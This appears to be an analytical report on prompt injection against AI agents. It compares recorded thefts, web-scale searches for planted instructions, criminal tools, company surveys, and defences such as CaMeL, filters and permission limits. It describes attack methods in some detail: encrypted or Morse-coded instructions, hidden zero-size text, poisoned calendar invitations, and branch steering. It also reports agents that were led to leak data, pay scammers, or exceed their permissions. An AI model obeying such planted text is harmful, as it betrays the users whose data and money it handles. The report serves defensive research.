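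Thieves stole more than $800 million in cryptocurrency between January and late May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026). The two Bankr thefts come to less than 0.1% of that, even if the whole $440,000 that Yu Xian traced belonged to Bankr's users. This supports the sceptics' claim that criminals have easier ways to make money. It is weaker evidence of how risky each agent is, because agents control only a small share of the world's cryptocurrency wallets. Thefts from agents could be rare overall and still be a serious danger to the few people who use them.

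The sceptics' base rate of 6% comes from ordinary software flaws. At that rate, criminals would have used about two of the survey's 35 demonstrations, and the chance that they had used none would be roughly one in nine. Finding no criminal use would therefore be mildly surprising if such crimes came to light as reliably as other exploits do. It would be less surprising given that some of the demonstrations were laboratory tests, with no specific flaw for a criminal to copy.

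Surveys of companies suggest that incidents are much more common. webpro255's list cites one by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, which sells products to control agents. In it, 65% of 418 organisations said they had had at least one security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. These included accidents as well as attacks, since respondents reported agents doing something unintended alongside exposed data and financial losses. The list also cites a report by OWASP, a software security organisation, of 450 prompt injection incidents in early 2026. Neither figure shows how many criminals hijacked an agent and harmed someone.

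The best-publicised hijacks since June 2026 have been demonstrations, including those at the Black Hat conference. Companies can take months to discover a theft and longer to explain it, so the record for this period is likely to change.

### Demonstrated harms without a known victim

Brodt and colleagues list what each attack achieved, so the harms can be checked one by one. The next table counts each of their 36 cases once, by its main result, and gives the closest case with a real attacker.

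| Result of the attack | Cases in the survey | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Stole data | 20 | Cline's publishing token, if the sorting agent was the way in |
| Ran the attacker's programs | 5 | Cline, with the same doubt |
| Spread from one agent or project to others | 2 | None |
| Controlled household devices and spied on the user | 1 | None |
| Moved money | 1 | The Morse code theft |
| Other, such as false answers or a hidden flaw in code | 7 | None |

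Demonstrated attacks and recorded breaches differ most on data theft. More than half the survey's cases ended with stolen data, often from an office assistant or a browser agent. No criminal in the real cases above stole a company's files by emailing its assistant, the way the EchoLeak researchers did in their test. Thieves did steal records in the Drift and Vercel cases, but they used tokens to get them.

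Researchers keep finding new ways to carry out this kind of theft. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Adversa made Grok leak a user's chats and personal information by asking it to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. The instructions were unreadable to safety filters, but Grok decrypted and followed them. The Morse code theft worked in much the same way, by hiding an instruction in a form that the model would decode. Adversa had warned of the flaw in June, and the attack still worked when the report came out.

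Self-spreading attacks on AI agents also have no known victims. Besides the two in the table, researchers built Morris II, an email worm that stole data and copied itself into AI assistants' replies. Criminals do release worms that spread among programmers. One in April 2026 stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to poison every package those developers could publish, but it was an ordinary program that needed no AI model to spread.

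The real cases also include no attacks on an agent's memory or on household devices. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate devices in the user's home and secretly stream video of the user. Most criminals probably couldn't make money from that, although a stalker might want to do it.

The one clear breach fits Herley's point that a thief has to turn access into money. A cryptocurrency transfer pays the attacker at once and no bank can reverse it, whereas someone who steals a company's files still has to find a buyer or blackmail the owner. But cryptocurrency thefts are also the easiest to notice, because the transfer appears on a public ledger within seconds.

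## Attacks seen in the wild, and breaches that go unseen

Copying a company's files through its AI assistant is harder to detect than a cryptocurrency transfer. The lack of recorded file thefts could mean that criminals seldom try, that their attempts fail, or that victims don't notice. Attempts are the easiest to measure, because researchers can find instructions planted on public web pages. Several teams searched for them in 2025 and 2026 and found thousands, but confirmed no victims.

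### Searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were necessary because most pages with such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

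Many of the injections that remained were fairly harmless. Some site owners hid jokes that would make an AI assistant change its tone, and others wanted assistants to add context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete files from the user's computer. The data theft example it published was a site author's experiment, and Google thought the file deletion example was unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the more advanced data theft methods researchers published in 2025.

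Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year, but three months is a short period. Google also gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google reported no victims, but its method could hardly have found any, because an archived page doesn't record what an agent did after reading it.

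In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases. They checked the 27,860 matches partly by hand and concluded that 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Site operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own pages, and visitors had placed 2% in comments or forum messages. Some of the operators could be criminals, since scammers run websites too, but many only wanted to interfere with software that copies their content. The most common text in the study's full collection was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

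Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would obey injections while summarising a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text. These tests covered summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would send money or files.

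So far this supports the sceptics, because injections on the public web are rare, mostly not criminal and often ineffective. But both teams searched for known phrases, which makes crude attacks easier to find. A search for phrases telling an AI to ignore earlier instructions would have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned an AI. Google acknowledges that its search may miss unusual wording, which may partly explain why it found little sophistication.

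### Pages that target advertising checks and payments

Security companies have published more alarming examples from their own monitoring. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described 22 techniques that people had used to write or hide injections on live websites. It couldn't see which injections had worked, so it graded their severity by their intended effect. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database therefore counted as "critical", even if no agent obeyed it. Data destruction made up 14% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, second to making a model produce irrelevant text, at 29%.

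The most elaborate example was a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer had hidden 24 attempts to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve the page. Some of the text had a font size of zero or sat outside the visible part of the page. Some was in code that the browser would decode only after the page loaded, and some repeated the instruction in several languages. The scammer needed only one attempt to succeed, and trying so many suggests that they didn't know which would.

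Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertising checker in real use. If this one did, it would have harmed the people who bought the glasses, and they would have no reason to suspect prompt injection.

In April, Sewani described ten more examples for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, but identified no victims. One page had hidden instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, which Sewani considers ready for immediate use in an attack. Other examples look more like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, another would fill a summary with the word "cows", and a third has the label "AI funnies" in the page's code. A request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

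Sewani found similar wording on several sites and thought it pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections. But since many of those came from site owners with no criminal aim, people may have copied text from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

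In the summer, the security company Zscaler found a more clearly criminal case. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as the documentation for a Python library. The scammer had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would find it. In hidden text, the scammer claimed that the agent could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency would receive a fake key. The same person had ten GitHub projects that linked to similar sites.

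Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models in a test environment without real money. Four paid. The scammer's wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, so Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier scams. The website also showed the payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the exact amount would not have proved that someone's agent had been hijacked.

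A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and had hidden text claiming that the site was DeBank's official address. Two of the 26 models accepted the claim, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison. Zscaler confirmed no victims of either scam.

A public incident database nevertheless lists both scams as having caused real losses. Its AI-written entry, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), cites Zscaler's work and classifies the financial harm as "realized, not just potential". Such databases can therefore include unconfirmed breaches and omit real ones.

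The three companies' examples also overlap. Unit 42's list includes the $5,000 PayPal page that Forcepoint reported and a running shoe site that Zscaler linked to the licence key scam, so adding up the reports would count some pages twice. The overlap may mean that few such pages exist, but companies also share their discoveries and tend to publish the most striking ones.

### Criminal tools from about $150 a month

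Criminals are also selling each other tools for prompt injection. The email security company Proofpoint found advertisements for them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions (reported by Tarre (2026) in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, 30 July).

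The calendar tool shows why these attacks need no mistake by the victim. An invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it. If they ask an assistant to summarise their meetings, the assistant reads the invitation's description, which looks like an agenda but includes the attacker's instructions. In the sample Proofpoint examined, the assistant was supposed to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

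Other tools may not work as well. One generated a PDF that looked like a harmless confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to email spreadsheets to an outsider. Proofpoint wasn't sure that an agent would act on text in that part of the file. Antivirus programs didn't flag the PDF because it contained no malware.

Proofpoint had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale, and it reported no victims. It speculated that criminals have little reason to change their habits while tricking people still works so well. Florêncio and Herley made the same argument about easier alternatives.

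The low price probably isn't what holds criminals back. Even someone making $3 per hijack, as in the licence key scam, could cover a $150 subscription with 50 payments a month. But an advertised price doesn't show that anyone pays it or that the tool works as promised. Three of the four kinds of tool produce emails, attachments or invitations, which would never appear in a search of the public web.

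### Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data

In an unusual case in December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, was sending instructions to AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), he had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool for managing cloud services. After about an hour, some ordinary requests started returning errors. Several of the errors contained a long block of English text with instructions for the agent to provide information that the requests did not need.

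The text contained requests for the user's login name, the email address attached to their code, their IP address and the location of their project's code. It also contained requests for the names of the agent and model they were using, and for the agent's task, instructions and available tools. An attacker could use much of this to prepare a more precise injection, though there is no sign that Alibaba Cloud intended to.

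The developer checked whether someone had tampered with his connection and found that the replies carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address. They appeared only when a request included the exact text that identifies the official tool, and a small change to that text brought back normal errors. He ran these checks only on his own computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the problem. But Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the instructions.

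The company called them a security measure. It said that a high rate of requests from an AI agent had triggered its defences against abuse, and that it wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. A high request rate doesn't fully explain the developer's test, in which a single request brought back the text, although his earlier heavy use may have marked his account or computer.

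The case has no confirmed victim. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had supplied it. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. On this evidence the case isn't a breach, and it counts as an attempted one only if we regard the company as an attacker.

It does show that an injection can come from a source that both the user and the agent have good reason to trust. A certificate proves who sent a reply but doesn't make the instructions inside it safe. No web archive would have recorded these replies, because the service sent them only to clients that identified themselves as the official tool. The developer investigated because his requests had stopped working, and he might never have looked if the service had returned the normal results along with its questions.

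### Where web searches can't look

The best-documented attacks on agents have mostly come through other channels. The EchoLeak researchers used email, the thief who emptied Grok's wallet posted a message on X, and someone could have attacked Cline through the title of a bug report on GitHub. Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. Google has said it will study social media separately.

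Criminals do try that last route. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the software company Datadog found malicious bug reports and proposed code changes in two of its public projects. They came from hackerbot-claw, an AI agent built to attack automated workflows on GitHub, including ones that use language models. It targeted various projects in early 2026. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week and uses language models to help look for malicious ones, but smaller projects may have nobody checking for them.

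Common Crawl also misses many websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched two other services, which find servers by scanning internet addresses instead of following links, and found injections on another 1,757 hosts, about six times as many as in Common Crawl. The team searched these services only for known phrases, so the results can't give a rate for the whole web, but they do show that a count from Common Crawl is well below the true number.

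Attackers can evade a search even on pages it covers. Text that a browser assembles after loading may not be in an archived copy, and a search for English phrases won't match Morse code. A site can also show one version of a page to agents and another to everyone else.

Private messages are the largest gap in the evidence. Email companies could best fill it, since they already scan mail for phishing, and Microsoft now quarantines messages that contain prompt injections. We would learn more about attempts on office assistants from a regular count of those messages than from another search of public websites.

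### Why a victim may not notice or report a breach

The Arena competition showed that a hijacked agent often gives its user no sign that anything is wrong. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test at Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email hijacked an email-summarising assistant every time. The assistant was deliberately simple and had no special protection, but a person who relies on summaries may never read the original email closely enough to become suspicious.

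The company's logs may not reveal a hijack, since it can look like any other authorised request. Many companies also don't watch their agents closely. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, says companies in its survey did not actively monitor or secure 47% of their agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), another industry survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for shutting down agents they no longer used.

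Companies that sell solutions to these problems sponsored both surveys, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But a company can't check the logs of an agent it doesn't know it has. An old agent may also keep its access to a mailbox or database long after people stop paying attention to it.

A company that does discover a theft may blame the wrong cause. Its investigators would need to find the text that hijacked the agent, and Proofpoint's calendar sample shows that attackers may try to have it deleted. If the text is gone, a stolen password could seem more likely. Even Cline's detailed account leaves some doubt about whether that attack began with a hijack.

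Companies also often have no duty to tell the public about a breach. Laws that require them to report breaches mostly concern personal data, so a company that lost its takeover plans might not have to tell anyone. A company that did report a breach might not have to mention that its agent had been hijacked. Vendors also have reasons to stay quiet, and three paid researchers for finding hijacks but did not announce the flaws.

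However, there is good reason to doubt that a large number of breaches are hidden. Thieves who sell stolen files or use them for blackmail risk exposing the theft. If criminals were regularly robbing companies through their AI assistants, some of the files should have turned up for sale, and investigators should have traced some of them back to the assistants. This argument doesn't apply to spies or business rivals, who can use what they steal without revealing it.

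The number of recorded breaches alone can't settle the question. With invented figures, two very different situations could produce the same record:

| | Few attempts | Many hidden breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach a useful agent | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 2% |
| Actual breaches | 4 | 400 |
| Share of breaches that victims notice | 50% | 5% |
| Share of noticed breaches that become public | 50% | 5% |
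| Breaches on record | 1 | 1 |

The evidence fits the first column better for cryptocurrency and public websites. Victims can easily see that cryptocurrency is missing, and searches of public websites found few serious attempts. Nobody has published comparable data on attempts or undetected thefts for office assistants, so the absence of known thefts from company mailboxes is much weaker evidence that criminals aren't trying.

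### What surveys of companies count

In two widely cited surveys, 65% of 418 professionals and 88% of 919 organisations reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Only a handful of breaches are on public record, but the surveys use much broader definitions, so the gap is weak evidence that companies are hiding almost all their breaches. All four surveys in the table also have sponsors that sell products for managing or securing agents.

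| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | An agent-related security or privacy incident that they "experienced or suspected" | 88% | Gravitee |
| Cloud Security Alliance, first survey | An incident related to an AI agent | 65% | Token Security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, second survey | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% | Zenity |
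| NeuralTrust | A breach related to an AI agent | About 20% | NeuralTrust |

The share falls from 88% to about 20% as the wording gets closer to "breach". Wording probably explains some of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the surveys asked different people.

The 65% figure comes from an online survey carried out in January by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The 418 respondents were individual IT and security professionals, though later writers often call them organisations. Token Security describes the incidents as involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include automation that few people would call an agent.

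Many of the incidents needed no attacker. According to Claw Times, 41% of respondents mentioned unintended actions in business processes and 31% mentioned delays to services. The Alliance says that data exposure was the most common effect, at 61%, but an employee's agent can expose data by putting a file in the wrong folder. The Alliance also says that every incident respondents reported had a material effect on the business. That is surprising, because companies usually catch some security incidents before they do any harm. Respondents may have reported only the incidents that caused trouble, or the questions may have led them to name an effect.

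Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) announced the second survey five days before the first was announced. This time the sponsor was Zenity, which hijacked several browsers' agents at the Black Hat conference. The Alliance's two estimates, published within a week of each other, differed by 18 percentage points. The second survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, which again can happen without an attacker.

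The 88% figure is harder to trace. Gravitee's original announcement refers to 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, not 919 organisations. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain in December 2025, all at companies with at least 250 employees.

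The larger number, 919, appears in later accounts. nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* refers to 919 organisations, whereas Claw Times refers to 919 "executives and practitioners". If Claw Times is right, several respondents could have worked for the same company. Gravitee may have added a second group of respondents to the original 750, which would explain the increase to 919, but neither account mentions one. nocode.tech also presents the report as new in summer 2026, although Gravitee had surveyed its 750 executives in December about the previous year's incidents.

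Gravitee's wording is the broadest of the four. A respondent who only suspected a privacy problem counts towards the 88%, as does one whose customer records were stolen. Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission. In an incident that nocode.tech quotes from the report, an agent meant only to read data used wider permissions than its owners had intended, which was a security failure but not an attack.

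NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) comes closest to counting breaches, and attributes most of them to prompt injection or data exposure. If criminals hijacked an agent in even a small part of its one in five, the public record would be missing many cases. But data exposure can be accidental, and a respondent's belief that prompt injection was the cause is hard to check. A more useful survey would ask whether an outsider's text had made an agent do something harmful, what the company lost, and how it knew.

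## What companies spend on agent security and what it buys

A company that doesn't know how often outsiders hijack its agents has little basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing this. Much of the spending is also hard to put a dollar figure on, because it includes delayed releases, slower agents and omitted features as well as staff and tools. Vendors also train models to ignore planted instructions as part of their general training, so the cost of that defense is hard to separate.

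### Bounties, acquisitions and disclosure

Bug bounties are among the most visible security costs. In October 2025, Google offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for attacks that make one of its main AI products take a harmful action, such as unlocking someone's front door through Google Home. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws of any kind from $20,000 to $100,000. These are maximum rewards rather than typical payments. Even 100 rewards at Google's highest rate would cost $3 million, which is little for a company of its size.

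Bug bounties pay people to report flaws, but a vendor can still leave a reported flaw unfixed, as Anthropic did with one in its Chrome extension that involved a forged click.

Security companies have paid much larger sums to buy companies that specialize in AI security. In September 2025 F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, and Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had built EchoLeak. These prices reflect what the buyers hope to earn from worried customers, so they don't measure how much safer agents became.

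Vendors' disclosures about their testing are better documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025.

| What the vendor had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the system | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
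| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

More than half of the agents had a way for outsiders to report flaws, but vendors published results from their own safety tests for only five. Vendors that published no results may still have run tests. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agents but published neither the method nor the results. The published tests covered safety in general, so they may not address hijacking.

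Disclosure was worst for agents sold to businesses, which often handle confidential files. Staufer and colleagues found no public answer to 66% of their safety questions about these agents, compared with 44% for chat products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some vendors have since published more, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.

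### Training on thousands of similar attacks

A study published in November 2026 shows why the number of attacks a vendor trains its agent on is a poor measure of how much the training improves the agent's security.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The researchers ran each against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks, yielding 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33%, yielding 4,282.

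They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attack methods that neither copy had seen in training. Two of the methods could revise an injection about 250 times. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful method hijacked it in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

The team repeated the comparison with a second model and with a second training method, in which the agent copies recorded examples of correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the worst result from the three attack methods in each case.

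| Model | Training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Learning from rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Copying examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Learning from rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Copying examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four cases, but only one difference is large. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots. The study compared trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that training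 made an agent easier to hijack than no training.

He and colleagues think the attackers had become repetitive. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating that trick on every task. Both attackers had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

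To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe the technique behind each attack, then scored how well the techniques in a collection accounted for attacks outside it. RL-Hammer's score soon levelled off, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell even as its collection grew. The researchers have not checked the scoring against human judgement and don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

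They also built their own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did, yet training on them produced the most resistant agents in all four cases. With the reward method, for example, the worst result for Qwen3-4B fell to 8 of 40. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, but when a vendor reports that it trained an agent on thousands of attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

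Training adds little delay once an agent is in use, but it can make the agent less useful by teaching it to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. After being trained to copy examples based on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed only 15% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 40%. The full PIPETTE method, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after this training, up from 62%. On the three models tested against attackers who repeatedly revised their attacks, the attackers succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Before training, one of those models had been hijacked in 92.5% of them.

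Vendors have to keep paying for this training. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably trick models that had seemed robust in public tests. They concluded that developers need to keep searching for new attacks.

### Filters that block too much

Input classifiers add little delay. In tests by He and colleagues, the filters PromptGuard and PIGuard added 0.7 to 1.5 seconds to a task. They do more harm when they block text the agent needs.

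*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much security filters interfere with legitimate work, using 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task includes at least one legitimate instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Most earlier tests had few such instructions, so a filter could score well by blocking every outside instruction.

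When nobody was attacking it, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of its tasks without a filter, 10% with the PIGuard filter, and none with a filter from Protect AI. A third filter, PromptGuard 2, caused no such loss but let 27% of attacks succeed. It also discards any document it flags as containing an injection, so GPT-4o completed only 21% of its tasks under attack. An attacker can use this to stop an agent from doing its job without hijacking it.

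### Fewer approval boxes

Asking users to approve risky actions takes little computing power, but Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, so adding more requests may provide little extra protection. A vendor could get better results by asking less often.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, describes a way to reduce how often an agent needs approval. The system tracks whether each piece of data comes from a trusted source. The agent needs approval only when it can't show that an action follows the security rules, for example because untrusted text may have influenced the action. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this kind of tracking cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, also plans its work to avoid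 unnecessary requests. It cut approvals by almost half in the best case, compared with an earlier design called Fides.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action based on it. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can approve once instead of ten times. But a user who approves an email with hidden instructions may authorise those too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals during harmless tasks and assumed that users would grant them, so their figures measure how often users are interrupted, not how many attacks they would catch.

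### Permissions for fixed and changing jobs

An agent with a fixed job, such as sorting Cline's bug reports, can have narrow permissions and lose almost no usefulness. A general assistant is harder to restrict because nobody knows beforehand what its next task will require.

Li and colleagues tested Progent, a system that automatically sets an agent's permissions and updates them as the agent works. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 38% to 2%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 7%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, task completion fell less, from 52% to 25%. Each task offered between 27 and 39 tools. Progent often misjudged which ones the agent would need, and these mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

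*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a small preliminary test of a defence that ordinary software enforces. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had raised the success rate against several defences inside or around the model from near zero to over 90%. The two teams used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the low rates in the 2026 test fit what we'd expect from a defence that doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording.

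### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and nine colleagues published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. This model never sees the notes.
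2. When the program needs the summary, a second model reads the notes and writes it. This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each use of a tool.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the notes to email them to a stranger, it won't work because the program has no step for that and the notes can't add one. The attacker could still distort the summary. Security rules can limit other damage, for example by allowing private data to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

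*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. A revised version of the CaMeL paper gave a figure of 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point to two further drawbacks. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate that handling ten emails could take more than ten seconds, though this estimate uses the speed of GPT-4 and may be too high for newer models. Someone also has to write and maintain rules for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

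CaMeL seems to reduce agents' usefulness less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of agents doing professional tasks, using five models. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In a separate test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the same attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A vendor that relied on this test would see almost no security benefit for its best model and a clear loss of usefulness. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. CaMeL's main benefit is limiting attacks nobody has invented yet, and a test with a fixed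 list of attacks can't measure that.

The remaining 0.2% came from messages passed between agents, because CaMeL protected each agent separately. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting text in its message to a third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Making agents send instructions and outside data separately stopped every attack in the test, but it lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average in the professional tasks.

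CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when an agent can't plan its work in advance. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models for which Li and colleagues give full results. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, which CaMeL is built to prevent, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. Real work probably falls between the two tests, so neither 77% nor zero is a good estimate of how CaMeL would perform in an office.

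Agents that operate a computer through its screen raise a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs in advance to handle many possible screens. The programs averaged 213 lines and had about 40 branches for situations such as an unexpected cookie notice. Separate models then looked at the screen, and the software used their answers to choose a branch.

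Foerster and colleagues say their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts at each task. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks. The protected agent completed 62 of these within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on Fides, which consults the planning model again at every step, used almost 30 times as many.

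An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. In one test, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. This technique, called branch steering, lets an attacker misuse actions already in the program but not add new ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a later design, COBRA, which completed 36.8% of the tasks in a similar test, again with up to five attempts at each.

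### Whether the strongest protection costs the most

These results suggest a commercial reason for weak security. Vendors may be least willing to use the most effective protections, because these remove what buyers are paying for. Someone who asks an agent to deal with their inbox wants it to read a message and decide what to do next. CaMeL takes away much of the agent's freedom to do this, which prevents a stranger's message from hijacking it.

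The AgentDyn results for GPT-4o support this explanation.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters outside text | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside text | 10% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Limits permissions | 7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan but allows checked changes | 30% | 0.8% |
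| Protect AI | Filters outside text | 0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

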